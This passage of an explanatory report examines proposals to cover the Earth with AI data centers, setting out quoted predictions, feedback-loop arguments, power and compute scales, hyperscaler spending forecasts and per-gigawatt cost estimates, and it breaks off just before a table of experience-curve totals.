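# Covering the Earth with computation: what a very large AI buildout would cost, who could finance it, and what it does to the risk of conflict

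## What would it mean to cover the Earth with computation?

Companies train and run artificial intelligence in data centers, buildings full of specialized chips that draw electricity around the clock and turn nearly all of it into heat. So far, more chips have led to more capable models and wider use of them. The largest sites now need about as much power as a nuclear reactor supplies. Some of the people closest to this work expect construction to continue until data centers, with the solar panels and factories that support them, take up much of the planet's land. That would take unprecedented amounts of money, chips, energy and time. The competition to build them might also lead to conflict between the developers and the governments behind them.

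Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI (the company that makes ChatGPT), gave the best-known version of this idea in July 2025. He had recently visited a data center of roughly one gigawatt under construction in Abilene, Texas, and he told the comedian Theo Von in This Past Weekend's *#599* (2025) that he guessed "a lot of the world gets covered in data centers over time". He then wondered about putting them in space instead, perhaps as a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors around a star. Later in the conversation, he said he expected data centers to tile the Earth in the short term and "in the long term also". He gave no date or quantity, and his company needs the data centers.

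Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and for years its chief scientist, had said much the same thing earlier and with more confidence. The film-maker Tonje Hessen Schei recorded him between 2016 and 2019, according to a description reprinted by the Lifeboat Foundation, and The Guardian released the footage as *Ilya* (2023). In it Sutskever compares the development of AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system that can do any job a person can do, only better) to an avalanche, and calls it "pretty likely" that solar panels and data centers will cover "the entire surface of the earth". He also argues that teams racing to build AGI first will have less time to make it care about people, so several countries should build it together.

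Neither of them explained why landowners would go along. Casey Handmer, a physicist who runs the synthetic-fuel company Terraform Industries, gave an economic reason in 2024. A one-gigawatt data center with its own solar panels and batteries would occupy about 20,000 acres, almost all of it panels, and Handmer estimated that the whole development would cost about $60 billion at 2024 prices, or $3 million an acre. A developer who spent only 3 percent of the budget on land could outbid farmers by offering close to $100,000 an acre, more than almost any land outside the big cities sells for, including prime farmland. Handmer expects this incentive to lead to panels covering the entire world, including the oceans, in about 20 years.

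The bidding argument is strong for the next site but much weaker for the last one. Each converted acre makes food scarcer and farmland more expensive, and each new data center competes with all the earlier ones, so the return on computing should fall as the price of land rises. The point where the two meet depends on how far demand for AI can grow, and Handmer mostly says that it is hard to imagine demand running out. The 20-year timeline also looks doubtful. According to Asimov Press' *The Sunlight Budget of Earth*, the world's solar panels now yield about 240 gigawatts of electricity on average. Panels on all land might yield 25,000 times that. Reaching that level within 20 years would require output to double about every sixteen months, while recent doublings have taken about three years.

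Elon Musk shares this ambition but favors putting the computers in space. In February 2026 he predicted that space would be the most economical place for AI within 36 months, and probably closer to 30, as Fortune (2026) reported. He argues that solar panels work five times as well in orbit and that "you can't scale very much on earth". Handmer had considered orbit in 2024 and found power and water thousands of times easier to get on the ground. He estimated that launch would add perhaps $30 a watt, though he allowed that SpaceX's Starship rocket could cut this a lot. Musk has a financial interest in the idea because he runs SpaceX, which would sell the launches. But if he is right about launch costs, the buildout could grow just as large and leave most land uncovered.

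### Two feedback loops

Today's construction workforce and budgets are far too small to build any of this. People who take the scenario seriously expect AI itself to speed up research first, and then industry.

An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Researchers improve AI largely by finding better algorithms and designing better chips. Once AI systems can do that work, each improvement provides more or better researchers, who find the next improvement sooner. Progress is faster still because a developer that has trained one capable system can run millions of copies of it at once. Chips and algorithms are already improving quickly without this feedback loop. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a Forethought research note that describes itself as rough, says that the computing power per dollar of AI chips doubles about every two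 years and the efficiency of algorithms doubles every year or less.

An industrial explosion is a feedback loop in which automated factories and robots build more factories and robots. No single robot has to copy itself, as long as the factories can together make all their own parts. Forethought expects the process to begin with AI systems directing human labor. The systems would watch manual workers through cameras and microphones, coach them in real time and reorganize their firms. This might raise physical output about tenfold, an estimate based on multiplying three loose guesses (a doubling of output per worker, a threefold gain from better management and a doubling of the number of manual workers). Robots would then replace the workers, and much later very small machines would replace the robots, since small things are quicker to build.

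The intelligence explosion creates demand for the industrial explosion because it makes cognitive work abundant while the resources it needs remain scarce. A developer with millions of AI researchers soon runs short of chips to run them, power for the chips, and laboratories to test their ideas. Each extra chip can now run a more valuable worker, so the developer will pay more for it. Elsewhere in the economy, physical work becomes the scarce input, and whoever automates it profits. AI can also help automate that work by designing and controlling robots. New factories then produce more chips and power, which allow more AI research. Forethought still expects the industrial explosion to start later and run slower, because data on physical tasks are expensive to gather and a complex factory takes longer to build than an AI system takes to train.

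It is unclear who would want all this output. People can use only so many cars, and an economy that serves them has no obvious reason to double every few months. Altman told Von that people will want "more and more and more" of what AI can do. The Daily Grail's *Future Slop*, an attack on the interview, calls the tiling idea deluded and doubts that most of humanity would want it. That is a serious objection to the plan, but the scenario doesn't require most of humanity to want it. States that fear each other could keep building long after consumers had enough, because an arms race has no natural point at which the rivals are satisfied. Demand would then come from rivalry, which would tie the size of the buildout to the risk of conflict.

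### Units and the ladder of scales

A watt measures power, the rate at which a device uses energy. A gigawatt is a billion watts, a terawatt is a thousand gigawatts, and a petawatt is a thousand terawatts. The power attributed to an AI chip depends on how much of the surrounding equipment is counted. The H100, an Nvidia chip commonly used as a standard for comparison, draws about 700 watts by itself. Handmer fits roughly a million of them into a one-gigawatt facility, which allows 1,000 watts for each chip and its share of everything else. That may be optimistic, since a server with eight chips can draw 12 kilowatts, or 1,500 watts per chip, before counting the building's cooling.

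FLOP/s stands for floating-point operations per second, the number of arithmetic operations a computer does each second on numbers with a fractional part. A chip can do far more of these per second on short, less precise numbers, which are good enough for most AI work, than on long, more precise ones.

Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on things that last, such as chips, buildings and power plants. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates the Abilene site's capex at $32 billion.

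Installed capacity is a stock, measured in gigawatts, while added capacity is a flow, measured in gigawatts per year. In conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *China is killing the US on energy*, Handmer used the flow to explain why developers choose natural gas now and won't be able to later. He argued that gas turbines can keep up with one new gigawatt a year indefinitely, but would fall short somewhere before additions reached 50 or 100 gigawatts a year. If nothing wore out, adding 100 gigawatts a year would bring installed capacity to one terawatt in ten years, and to the 6,000 terawatts that all land might support in 60,000 years. If chips last five years, installed capacity would stop growing at 500 gigawatts, because every new chip would then replace an old one. Reaching 6,000 terawatts would therefore require annual additions to keep growing.

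Six levels of electrical power cover the distance. The figures count whole facilities, and the chip numbers use Handmer's 1,000 watts per H100.

| Power for AI | Comparison | H100s | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigawatt | One large nuclear reactor | 1 million | Observed |
| 100 gigawatts | Over 20 percent of US electricity production | 100 million | Forecast |
| 1 terawatt | Four times the average output of the world's solar panels | 1 billion | Extrapolated |
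| 18 terawatts | Roughly the world's energy use | 18 billion | Extrapolated |
| 100 terawatts | Five times the world's energy use | 100 billion | Extrapolated |
| 6,000 terawatts | Solar panels on all land | 6 trillion | Extrapolated |

Abilene is at the bottom of the scale. Epoch AI compares its electricity needs to those of the population of Seattle and its plot to more than 450 soccer fields, and estimates that it has over 250 times the computing power of the machine that trained GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. In the podcast episode *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, the former OpenAI researcher described a single 100-gigawatt training cluster in 2030 that would cost a trillion dollars.

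World energy supply passed 600 exajoules in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026). That is an average of about 19 terawatts, slightly more than the fourth level's 18 terawatts. Much of the world's supply is the heat content of fuel, most of which engines and power plants waste, so 18 terawatts of electricity would do much more useful work than the present supply.

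The top level is about 6,000 terawatts, which is the Earth's 149 million square kilometers of land multiplied by 40 watts per square meter, the day-and-night average of an efficient solar panel in a sunny place. This is closer to a ceiling than to an estimate, because the land area includes places like Antarctica that are not sunny, and Handmer's own one-gigawatt design produces only about 12 watts per square meter. The top level is between 22 and 23 doublings above a single Abilene.

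### All the sunlight

Handmer also worked out how much computing the planet could run if it used every bit of its sunlight. The Earth intercepts about 173,000 terawatts. He gives all of it to H100s at 700 watts each, with 60 trillion FLOP/s per chip:

173,000 terawatts ÷ 700 watts ≈ 247 trillion chips

247 trillion chips × 60 trillion FLOP/s ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP/s

This is an upper bound that nobody could build. Handmer assumes that panels cover land and sea and turn all sunlight into electricity, and he leaves no energy for cooling, networks or living things. The 173,000 terawatts also include light that clouds and air reflect or absorb before it reaches the ground. The top rung of the ladder uses about one twenty-ninth of that total.

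Handmer converts the total into human brains. He assumes that a brain performs about 10¹⁷ operations per second, which makes the sunlit Earth equivalent to about 150 billion people. This result depends on the figure for the brain, which nobody knows well. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) estimated it using four methods, with advice from more than 30 experts. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, he concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to do what a brain does, given the right software. At that figure, the same chips would be equivalent to 15 trillion people, a hundred times as many.

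Carlsmith's plausible range covers four orders of magnitude. Handmer's figure is at its upper end, and some estimates are far outside it. The machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers has argued for at least 10²¹, at which all of the Earth's sunlight would run only 15 million brains. Handmer thinks the Earth could support about 5 quadrillion minds if computers became as energy-efficient as the brain, which runs on 20 watts. Dividing 173,000 terawatts of sunlight by 20 watts gives nearly 9 quadrillion. His figure is lower because he rounded the number of H100s per brain down from about 1,700 to 1,000.

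The choice of numerical precision changes the result almost as much as the choice of brain. Handmer's 60 trillion FLOP/s is the H100's speed on high-precision numbers. On the 8-bit numbers that many AI systems use, a server with eight chips performs roughly 30 quadrillion operations per second. That is nearly 4 quadrillion per chip, about sixty times his figure. If each server draws 12 kilowatts, the 6,000 terawatts from land alone could run 500 billion servers, for a total of 1.5 × 10²⁸ operations per second, the same total Handmer reached using all the sunlight on Earth.

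## How much AI computing capacity is being built, and what is forecast for 2030?

Five American companies pay for most of the buildout: Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. They are the largest hyperscalers, companies that run huge cloud data centers and use the computers themselves or rent them to others, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Their capital spending is the best-documented measure of the buildout because they have to report it every quarter. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) collects the figures from company filings. The five spent about $150 billion a year in 2022 and 2023. Spending then rose by half in 2024 and by more than two-thirds in 2025, and in June 2026 Wachter and Wachter expected it to double.

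Several companies have since raised their plans. The figures in the last column below come from *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026), a German stock-market analysis, which compiled them after the third-quarter results. All amounts are in billions of dollars at current prices.

| Company | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, forecast in June | 2026, latest plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 83 | 132 | 200 | 220 |
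| Alphabet | 31 | 53 | 91 | 180 | 200 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 44 | 65 | 175 | 170 |
| Meta | 31 | 39 | 72 | 135 | 140 |
| Oracle | 5 | 7 | 21 | 65 | 92.5 |
| Total | 155 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 822.5 |

The new total slightly exaggerates the increase because it includes $92.5 billion for Oracle that covers the year to May 2027. Wachter and Wachter use the same period for their 2027 estimate of $105 billion for the company. The other four companies' combined plans have risen from $690 billion to $730 billion, because Amazon and Alphabet each added $20 billion.

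Companies have already spent much of this money. Amazon's capital expenditure was $77.3 billion between July and September 2026. IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026) puts Alphabet's at $51.4 billion, more than double a year earlier, and Meta (2026) reported $34.9 billion. Together, these three companies spent more in that quarter than all five did in 2022.

The five-company total includes spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, and leaves out other builders. Wachter and Wachter count another $38 billion in 2025 from Elon Musk's xAI and four "neoclouds", smaller companies that rent out AI chips. The German analysis puts 2026 capex at $85.6 billion for SpaceX, which now owns xAI but also builds rockets, and $65 billion for the neoclouds CoreWeave and Nebius combined. Adding these three companies brings the 2026 total to about $970 billion.

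Wachter and Wachter calculate that their $755 billion equals 2.4 percent of American GDP. The telecommunications boom of the late 1990s peaked at about 1.5 percent. The 2.4 percent figure is rough, since the companies also build abroad.

### Gigawatts added

Companies publish their spending but seldom their total power capacity, so gigawatt figures come from outside analysts. Dylan Patel, who founded the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gave a widely used set in August 2026 in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, an episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast. He offered a hypothetical in which the world adds 30 gigawatts of AI computing in 2026, 50 in 2027 and roughly 70 in 2028, and he called the host's figure of 80 for 2028 the upper bound. He didn't specify whether he meant the servers alone or whole facilities, which usually draw 10 to 40 percent more than their servers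 because of cooling and electrical losses.

Dylan Patel said that the 2026 additions would not double the installed wattage, which implies a stock of more than 30 gigawatts at the start of the year. If operators retire few chips, the world would then pass 100 gigawatts, the second level of the ladder, during 2027 and have more than 180 by the end of 2028. Computing power would grow faster than wattage, because he estimates that the newest chips deliver three to five times the performance per watt of the previous generation.

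Dylan Patel's projection would have looked extreme a year earlier. In August 2025, RCR Wireless' *DC capex to rise 21% annually through 2029* (2025) reported that the market research firm Dell'Oro Group expected just over 50 gigawatts of new data center capacity worldwide over five years, with a possible dip in 2026. Patel projects that companies will add that much in 2027 alone.

Spending is a poor guide to how much hardware is delivered, because prices are rising too. The research firm TrendForce expects shipments of AI servers to grow by almost 36 percent in 2027 and their value by more than 90 percent, to nearly $920 billion, according to the Taiwanese newspaper report *研調：2027年 CSP 資本支出總額破1.5兆美元 AI 伺服器產值年增90%* (聯合新聞網, 2026). Buyers would therefore pay about 40 percent more per server. Some of the increase would pay for larger and faster machines, and some would go to suppliers of memory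 chips and other scarce parts.

### Why estimates for 2027 differ by a factor of two

Forecasts of 2027 capex run from a little over $1 trillion to about $2 trillion. They come from the credit-rating agencies Moody's (reported in Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all'AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027*, 2026) and S&P Global Ratings (*AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027*), the banks JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs (both reported in Bloomberg's *JPMorgan Sees $450 Billion AI Debt Blitz in 2027 Before Plateau*, 2026), and TrendForce (reported in Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*).

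| Forecaster | 2027 capex | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Moody's | Over $1 trillion | The five hyperscalers and CoreWeave |
| Wachter and Wachter | $1.09 trillion | The five hyperscalers |
| Goldman Sachs | $1.2 trillion | Hyperscalers' spending on AI |
| S&P | Over $1.3 trillion | The five hyperscalers and SpaceX |
| JPMorgan | $1.4 trillion | AI-related spending across the industry |
| TrendForce | Over $1.5 trillion | The five hyperscalers, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu |
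| Dylan Patel | About $2 trillion | Chip factories, chips, data centers and energy |

The choice of companies explains only part of the difference between these forecasts. The Moody's and S&P lists differ only in their sixth company, which is SpaceX in one and CoreWeave in the other. SpaceX is spending about $48 billion more than CoreWeave in 2026, and even if both doubled their budgets, the difference between them would explain only a third of the $300 billion gap. TrendForce also counts four Chinese companies, but they make up only a little over a tenth of its 2026 total, according to Evertiq's *AI server shipments forecast raised to 31% YoY in 2026* (2026). If that share holds, TrendForce's forecast implies roughly $1.35 trillion from the five American companies in 2027, about a quarter more than Wachter and Wachter expect.

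Timing and prices account for some of the remainder. In August TrendForce forecast growth of nearly 50 percent for 2027. It later raised this to 60 percent because servers and scarce components had become more expensive and some suppliers now demand payment in advance. Prepayments raise capex in 2027 without adding capacity that year, because the parts arrive later. Moody's figure is a threshold it thinks the companies could pass, so it is lower than a central estimate would be.

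Dylan Patel's number is larger mainly because he adds up the whole supply chain. He expects sales of chipmaking equipment to be about $200 billion in 2027, and data centers, AI chips and energy to bring the total well above $2 trillion. Chip manufacturers recover the cost of this equipment over several years through the prices hyperscalers pay for chips. His sum is therefore useful for estimating how much capital the industry needs in a year, but it would overstate the price of a data center. The date is also uncertain, because earlier in the same conversation he gave "more than $2 trillion" for 2028.

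The people making these forecasts have a poor recent record, and their estimates have mostly been too low. In October 2025, TrendForce's *CSP CapEx to Soar Past US$520 Billion in 2026* (2025) predicted that capital spending by eight companies would grow 24 percent, to more than $520 billion. TrendForce now expects $957 billion for the same eight plus ByteDance. Mint's *The AI spending boom is outrunning Wall Street estimates* (2026) reported that analysts have raised their 2027 estimates for the five hyperscalers by an average of 183 percent, compared with a usual revision of 33 percent. Their estimate for Alphabet rose from $82 billion to $301 billion.

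A simple correction for this bias would put 2027 near the top of the range. Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, expects a significant increase in 2027, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (2026), and Amazon plans one too. But analysts may now be overcorrecting after several recent forecasts that were too low, and higher prices account for some of the revisions.

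### Forecasts to 2031

Forecasts differ more after 2027. JPMorgan expects spending to level off in 2028, with companies planning no increase from one quarter to the next at some point in late 2027 or early 2028. It forecasts 151 gigawatts of new data center capacity between 2027 and 2031 at a cost of $7 trillion, or about $46 billion per gigawatt. That averages about 30 gigawatts and $1.4 trillion a year, the same annual spending as in 2027.

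Goldman Sachs forecasts spending of $7.6 trillion from 2026 to 2031, an average of about $1.3 trillion a year. The consulting firm McKinsey estimated in April 2025 that adding about 125 gigawatts of AI data center capacity by 2030 would cost $5.2 trillion, or $42 billion per gigawatt. These forecasters broadly agree on what a gigawatt costs, but they differ from Dylan Patel on how many the industry will build. He expects it to add 120 gigawatts in 2027 and 2028 alone, four-fifths of what JPMorgan expects in five years.

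Some people in the industry expect spending to keep rising. Wachter and Wachter quote Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, predicting "multiple trillions a year by 2028 or 2029". Amodei needs the capacity, so he has reason to encourage others to build it. Dwarkesh Patel expects total AI capital spending to exceed $10 trillion by the end of the decade.

None of these capacity forecasts comes near a terawatt by 2030. To reach a terawatt by the end of 2030 from 180 gigawatts at the end of 2028, the world would have to add about 410 gigawatts a year, nearly six times Dylan Patel's rate for 2028.

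### Two forecasts from 2024

In early 2024 journalists reported that Sam Altman was trying to raise as much as $7 trillion, chiefly for chip factories. Investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief, according to Epoch AI. The plan had no published schedule, but $7 trillion no longer looks absurd for the industry as a whole. The five hyperscalers spent $226 billion in 2024, and their total since the start of that year reached $607 billion by the end of 2025. It will reach about $1.4 trillion by the end of 2026 if they keep to their plans. If spending then continued at JPMorgan's figure of $1.4 trillion a year for the whole industry, the running total would reach $7 trillion around the end of 2030.

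But the companies are spending most of this on data centers and the equipment inside them. Dylan Patel puts spending on chipmaking equipment at $200 billion in 2027. At that rate, it would take 35 years to spend the $7 trillion that Altman hoped to raise for a single project.

In his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner made a more testable forecast. He extrapolated the growth of AI investment from about $150 billion in 2024 to $500 billion in 2026, $2 trillion in 2028 and $8 trillion in 2030. The table compares this with the five hyperscalers' capex, in billions of dollars. The last column subtracts their 2022 capex as a crude allowance for what they would have built anyway. Aschenbrenner gave figures only for even years, so those for 2025 and 2027 are interpolations.

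| Year | Aschenbrenner's forecast | Five hyperscalers | Less 2022 spending | Status of hyperscaler figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 150 | 226 | 71 | Observed |
| 2025 | 270 | 381 | 226 | Observed |
| 2026 | 500 | 820 | 665 | Company plans |
| 2027 | 1,000 | 1,090 | 935 | Forecast |

His forecast was roughly right, though somewhat too low by 2026. The allowance probably removes too much, since some of the 2022 spending was already for AI, and the table omits every other company. His forecasts for the largest single cluster, a group of chips that can train a model together, were also fairly accurate. He expected about 100,000 H100s in 2024, and xAI's Colossus had more. For 2026 he expected one gigawatt, costing tens of billions of dollars, which fits the Abilene site.

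The rest of Aschenbrenner's path is much steeper than current forecasts. His $2 trillion for 2028 matches Dylan Patel's expectation but is well above JPMorgan's $1.4 trillion. His $8 trillion for 2030 is almost six times JPMorgan's level and about a quarter of American GDP. He also expected a single 10-gigawatt cluster in 2028, which is up to twice the capacity that OpenAI is likely to have across all its sites at the end of 2026. His trillion-dollar cluster for 2030 would be ten times larger than the 2028 one. Aschenbrenner has a financial stake in the buildout through a hedge fund that invests in its suppliers. The fund sold some of its shares after losses in the summer of 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Amazon, Microsoft Double Down On AI Spending, Easing Chip Sector Concerns*.

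### Do longer lead times slow the buildout?

Epoch AI argued in 2025 that growth would slow as projects became larger. Investors don't know how much AI will earn, so they prefer to fund one expansion and see the returns before deciding on the next. Each expansion takes longer than the last. A developer can rent $30 million of chips almost immediately, but needs about six months to buy up to $1 billion worth. A $3 billion data center takes one to two years to build. A $30 billion expansion requires a chip manufacturer to upgrade a factory, which takes about two years, and a $300 billion expansion requires new factories, which take four or five.

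From these cases Epoch AI estimated that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year of lead time. It applied this to OpenAI, which then had computing equipment worth over $15 billion and was expanding it by a factor of 2.2 each year. At that pace OpenAI would have $1 trillion of equipment around 2030. (Epoch AI calls this a "trillion-dollar cluster", a term that covers all the equipment the company uses, at any number of sites.) Epoch AI estimated that longer lead times would delay this by about five years, to around 2035. The delay is more than two years, even though the growth amounts to fewer than two tenfold increases, because Epoch AI assumes that delays accumulate from one round of investment to the next.

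Growth has not slowed so far. Dylan Patel estimates that OpenAI began 2026 with two gigawatts and will end it with more than five, and that Anthropic started slightly lower and will also pass five. Power alone would therefore grow at least 2.5 times in a year, and better chips would increase computing capacity further. At JPMorgan's figure of $46 billion per gigawatt, a trillion dollars buys about 22 gigawatts. If OpenAI keeps growing by 2.2 times a year from five gigawatts, it will reach 22 in late 2028. Growth would have to drop immediately to about 20 percent a year to delay that until 2035.

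Companies have not waited for returns as the argument requires. Microsoft, for instance, raised its commitments under leases that had not yet begun from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026, according to Wachter and Wachter. Epoch AI had allowed for some of this, noting that xAI built Colossus in 122 days and that the effect might be only four months for each tenfold increase.

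The longest lead times may not have taken effect yet. Five gigawatts at $46 billion each comes to $230 billion, just short of the scale at which Epoch AI expects new chip factories to become the main constraint. Moody's finds that buyers have already reserved nearly all the memory for AI systems that manufacturers will make in 2027 and 2028, and that a grid connection can take up to ten years in some European hubs. When supply can't respond quickly, extra money raises prices first, as TrendForce's server figures show. Lead times could therefore slow growth in capacity well before they slow growth in spending.

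Even so, 2035 now looks too late a forecast for OpenAI to reach 22 gigawatts. Dylan Patel estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic are taking about a third of new capacity in 2026. If they kept that share and split it evenly, and the industry added only 30 gigawatts a year from 2027, as JPMorgan forecasts, OpenAI would add five gigawatts a year. It would then reach 22 during 2030, the year Epoch AI had forecast assuming no delays.

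## What would it cost, from one gigawatt to the whole Earth?

Any estimate for the upper levels of the ladder starts from the price of one gigawatt. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the typical price at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power: $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for land, the building, cooling and electrical equipment, and construction labor.

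The current version of the estimate, in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, is $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $26 billion for computing and $12 billion for construction. It is lower than the earlier figure because it counts more of the same data center's power, so the drop doesn't mean that prices have fallen. IT power includes the network switches and other machines around the servers, and Epoch AI assumes 1.14 watts of it for every watt of server power. Cooling, lighting and electrical losses add more, so the same data center costs about $30 billion per gigawatt of whole-facility power.

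### Why other estimates differ

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of chips. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports that the brokerage Bernstein estimated $35 billion for a one-gigawatt site full of Nvidia's GB200 racks (cabinets of servers). Nvidia had said $50 billion to $60 billion. Bernstein's analyst Stacy Rasgon suspected that Nvidia's figure assumed later chips, which would cost more per gigawatt.

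By June 2026 Bernstein's own estimate had moved most of the way there. A gigawatt of Vera Rubin, the generation due in large numbers in 2027, would cost $47 billion, with $32 billion for the racks and $15 billion for the infrastructure, according to 許, in *建1GW AI資料中心要470億美元！伯恩斯坦揭露輝達Vera Rubin天價建置成本*. That gigawatt must be the power of the whole facility, because its 3,557 racks at 220 kilowatts each draw only 783 megawatts. The price is therefore about $60 billion per gigawatt of rack power, over a third more than Epoch AI's $44 billion. Epoch AI uses one price for every generation of hardware because it finds that the cost of AI chips per watt has been almost flat over time. If Bernstein is right about Vera Rubin, that cost is starting to rise.

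Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, gives the highest figures. In June 2026 he said that gigawatt sites had started at $20 billion or $30 billion, now cost $50 billion or $60 billion and would soon reach $80 billion to $100 billion, according to El Financiero's *¿Cuánto cuesta construir una ‘fábrica de IA’?* (2026). In October he put the cost at $50 billion, including land and power, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia GTC Berlin Keynote*. His numbers are round and his company sells the most expensive part, but his October figure is close to Bernstein's $47 billion and to the $46 billion implied by JPMorgan's forecast.

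Estimates also differ in how much of the power supply they include. Bernstein's 2025 breakdown puts generators and turbines at about 6 percent of the total. Casey Handmer's estimate of $60 billion, at 2024 prices, includes enough solar panels and batteries to run the site without a grid. A company building one gigawatt can often rely on power plants that others have paid for. At a terawatt, most of the plants would have to be new, so an estimate that leaves them out is too low.

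### The cost per year

A data center's purchase price says little about what it costs to keep, because the chips wear out or become obsolete long before the building does. Epoch AI estimates that owning and running a gigawatt of IT power costs an American hyperscaler about $8.5 billion a year. To turn the purchase price into an annual cost, it multiplies the price by a capital recovery factor:

r(1 + r)ⁿ ÷ ((1 + r)ⁿ − 1)

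Here r is the annual return that investors require and n is the equipment's life in years. The same formula gives the payments on a fixed-rate mortgage, which repay the loan with interest in equal installments. With a 7 percent return and a five-year life, (1.07)⁵ is 1.403, and the factor is 0.07 × 1.403 ÷ 0.403, or 0.24. So $100 of chips costs $24 a year. Of that, $20 replaces the chips and the rest pays the investors.

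Epoch AI's methodology puts servers and networks at $26 billion and the facility at $12 billion. To get annual costs, it multiplies the first by 0.24 and the second by 0.13, which is lower because the facility lasts longer. This gives $6.2 billion and $1.6 billion a year. Electricity adds about $0.6 billion, since Epoch AI assumes a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour and equipment running at 71 percent of capacity on average. That leaves very little for maintenance, staff, taxes and water. Bernstein estimates $1.3 billion for electricity because it assumes 15 cents and constant full power, but this is still only a sixth of the annual depreciation it estimates.

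The chips' lifetime matters most. At 7 percent, the factor rises to 0.38 for a three-year life and falls to 0.19 for a seven-year one. Epoch AI's total for the gigawatt is about $13 billion a year if the IT equipment lasts three years, and $7 billion if it lasts seven. The required return matters less. CoreWeave's bond yields approached 15 percent in October 2026, and at that rate the five-year factor is 0.30, about a fifth higher than at 7 percent.

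Nobody knows which chip lifetime is right. Bernstein assumes six years, while Dwarkesh's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* assumes three, on the grounds that newer designs make older chips irrelevant. The answer depends on what is scarce. If chips are hard to get, owners will keep running old ones as long as they earn more than their electricity costs. If power or land is scarce, owners have reason to scrap old chips early, because a new chip in the same place could do several times the work. The largest buildouts are short of land by definition, so the shorter lifetime and its higher annual cost are more likely there.

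### Multiplying up the ladder

The table below assumes that each gigawatt costs $44 billion in capital and $8.5 billion a year. It counts whole facilities, which Epoch AI prices at $30 billion per gigawatt, but it uses $44 billion because that is closer to what Bernstein and JPMorgan expect a whole facility to cost now. At $30 billion, the capital costs would be about a third lower. Every row after the first is an extrapolation at roughly 2025 prices and technology.

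The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) puts world GDP in 2026 at $126 trillion at market exchange rates. For world wealth, the table uses household net worth at the end of 2025, which McKinsey estimates at $570 trillion (Lichtenberg, *McKinsey*, 2026). UBS's *Global Wealth Report 2026* (2026) supports this estimate. The wealth bands in the report add up to $518 trillion across 56 markets, which UBS believes hold over 92 percent of the world total.

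| Power for AI | Capital cost | Compared with a year's world GDP | Compared with household wealth | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigawatt | $44 billion | 0.03% | 0.01% | $8.5 billion |
| 100 gigawatts | $4.4 trillion | 3.5% | 0.8% | $850 billion |
| 1 terawatt | $44 trillion | 35% | 8% | $8.5 trillion |
| 18 terawatts | $792 trillion | 6 times | 1.4 times | $153 trillion |
| 100 terawatts | $4,400 trillion | 35 times | 8 times | $850 trillion |
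| 6,000 terawatts | $264,000 trillion | 2,100 times | 460 times | $51,000 trillion |

McKinsey also reports a much larger figure, nearly $1.8 quadrillion for all the assets on the world's balance sheet. That is more than 18 terawatts of data centers would cost at today's prices, but it counts much of the same wealth about three times. A house, for example, is a real asset, the mortgage on it is a financial asset, and the deposits that fund the mortgage are another. McKinsey puts the real assets alone, including all the world's land, buildings and machines, at $620 trillion, which is less than the data centers would cost.

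A terawatt would be expensive but not absurd. Spread over ten years, the capital would take 3.5 percent of world GDP each year, though how much of that savers would supply is a separate question. Once finished, a terawatt would cost about 7 percent of GDP a year, so the AI would have to earn at least that much. At 15 terawatts, the annual cost would equal current world GDP. Today's economy could not pay to keep 18 terawatts running even if the data centers were free.

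The bottom rows are not spending forecasts, because the $44 billion is a price for buying a little more of what the world already makes, using workers and materials that other industries can spare. Nobody could place an order worth 2,100 years of world output at any price. An economy able to build on that scale would have to be far larger than ours, and its prices would be different.

The cost in the last row means little, because no customers could pay it. Bernstein estimated in 2025 that Nvidia's gross profit made up about 29 percent of all spending on an AI data center. If that share held for the whole Earth, Nvidia's gross profit alone would be $77,000 trillion, about 600 times world GDP.

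### Experience curves

Producers usually get cheaper as they gain experience. An experience curve describes this with a fixed percentage, the learning rate, by which the cost of a unit falls each time cumulative output doubles. If the current cost is C₀ and producers have made x₀ units so far, then after x units the cost is

C(x) = C₀ × (x ÷ x₀)⁻ᵇ

and the learning rate is 1 − 2⁻ᵇ. With a learning rate of 20 percent, for example, b is 0.32, and four doublings bring the cost down to 0.8⁴, or 41 percent of where it started. Solar panels have fallen in price at roughly that rate for decades, which makes them one of the faster cases.

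Dylan Patel's figures imply that the world will have about 60 gigawatts of AI capacity at the end of 2026. One terawatt is four doublings away from there, and covering all land is between 16 and 17. Builders pay for each gigawatt at the price of its day, so the total is the sum along the curve. For growth from x₀ to X it comes to

C₀x₀ ÷ (1 − b) × ((X ÷ x₀)¹⁻ᵇ − 1)

The next table applies this separately to the $30 billion for chips and other computing hardware and the $14 billion for buildings and power equipment. It counts the first 60 gigawatts at today's price. The learning rates are assumptions. The first row assumes no learning, so it repeats the earlier totals.

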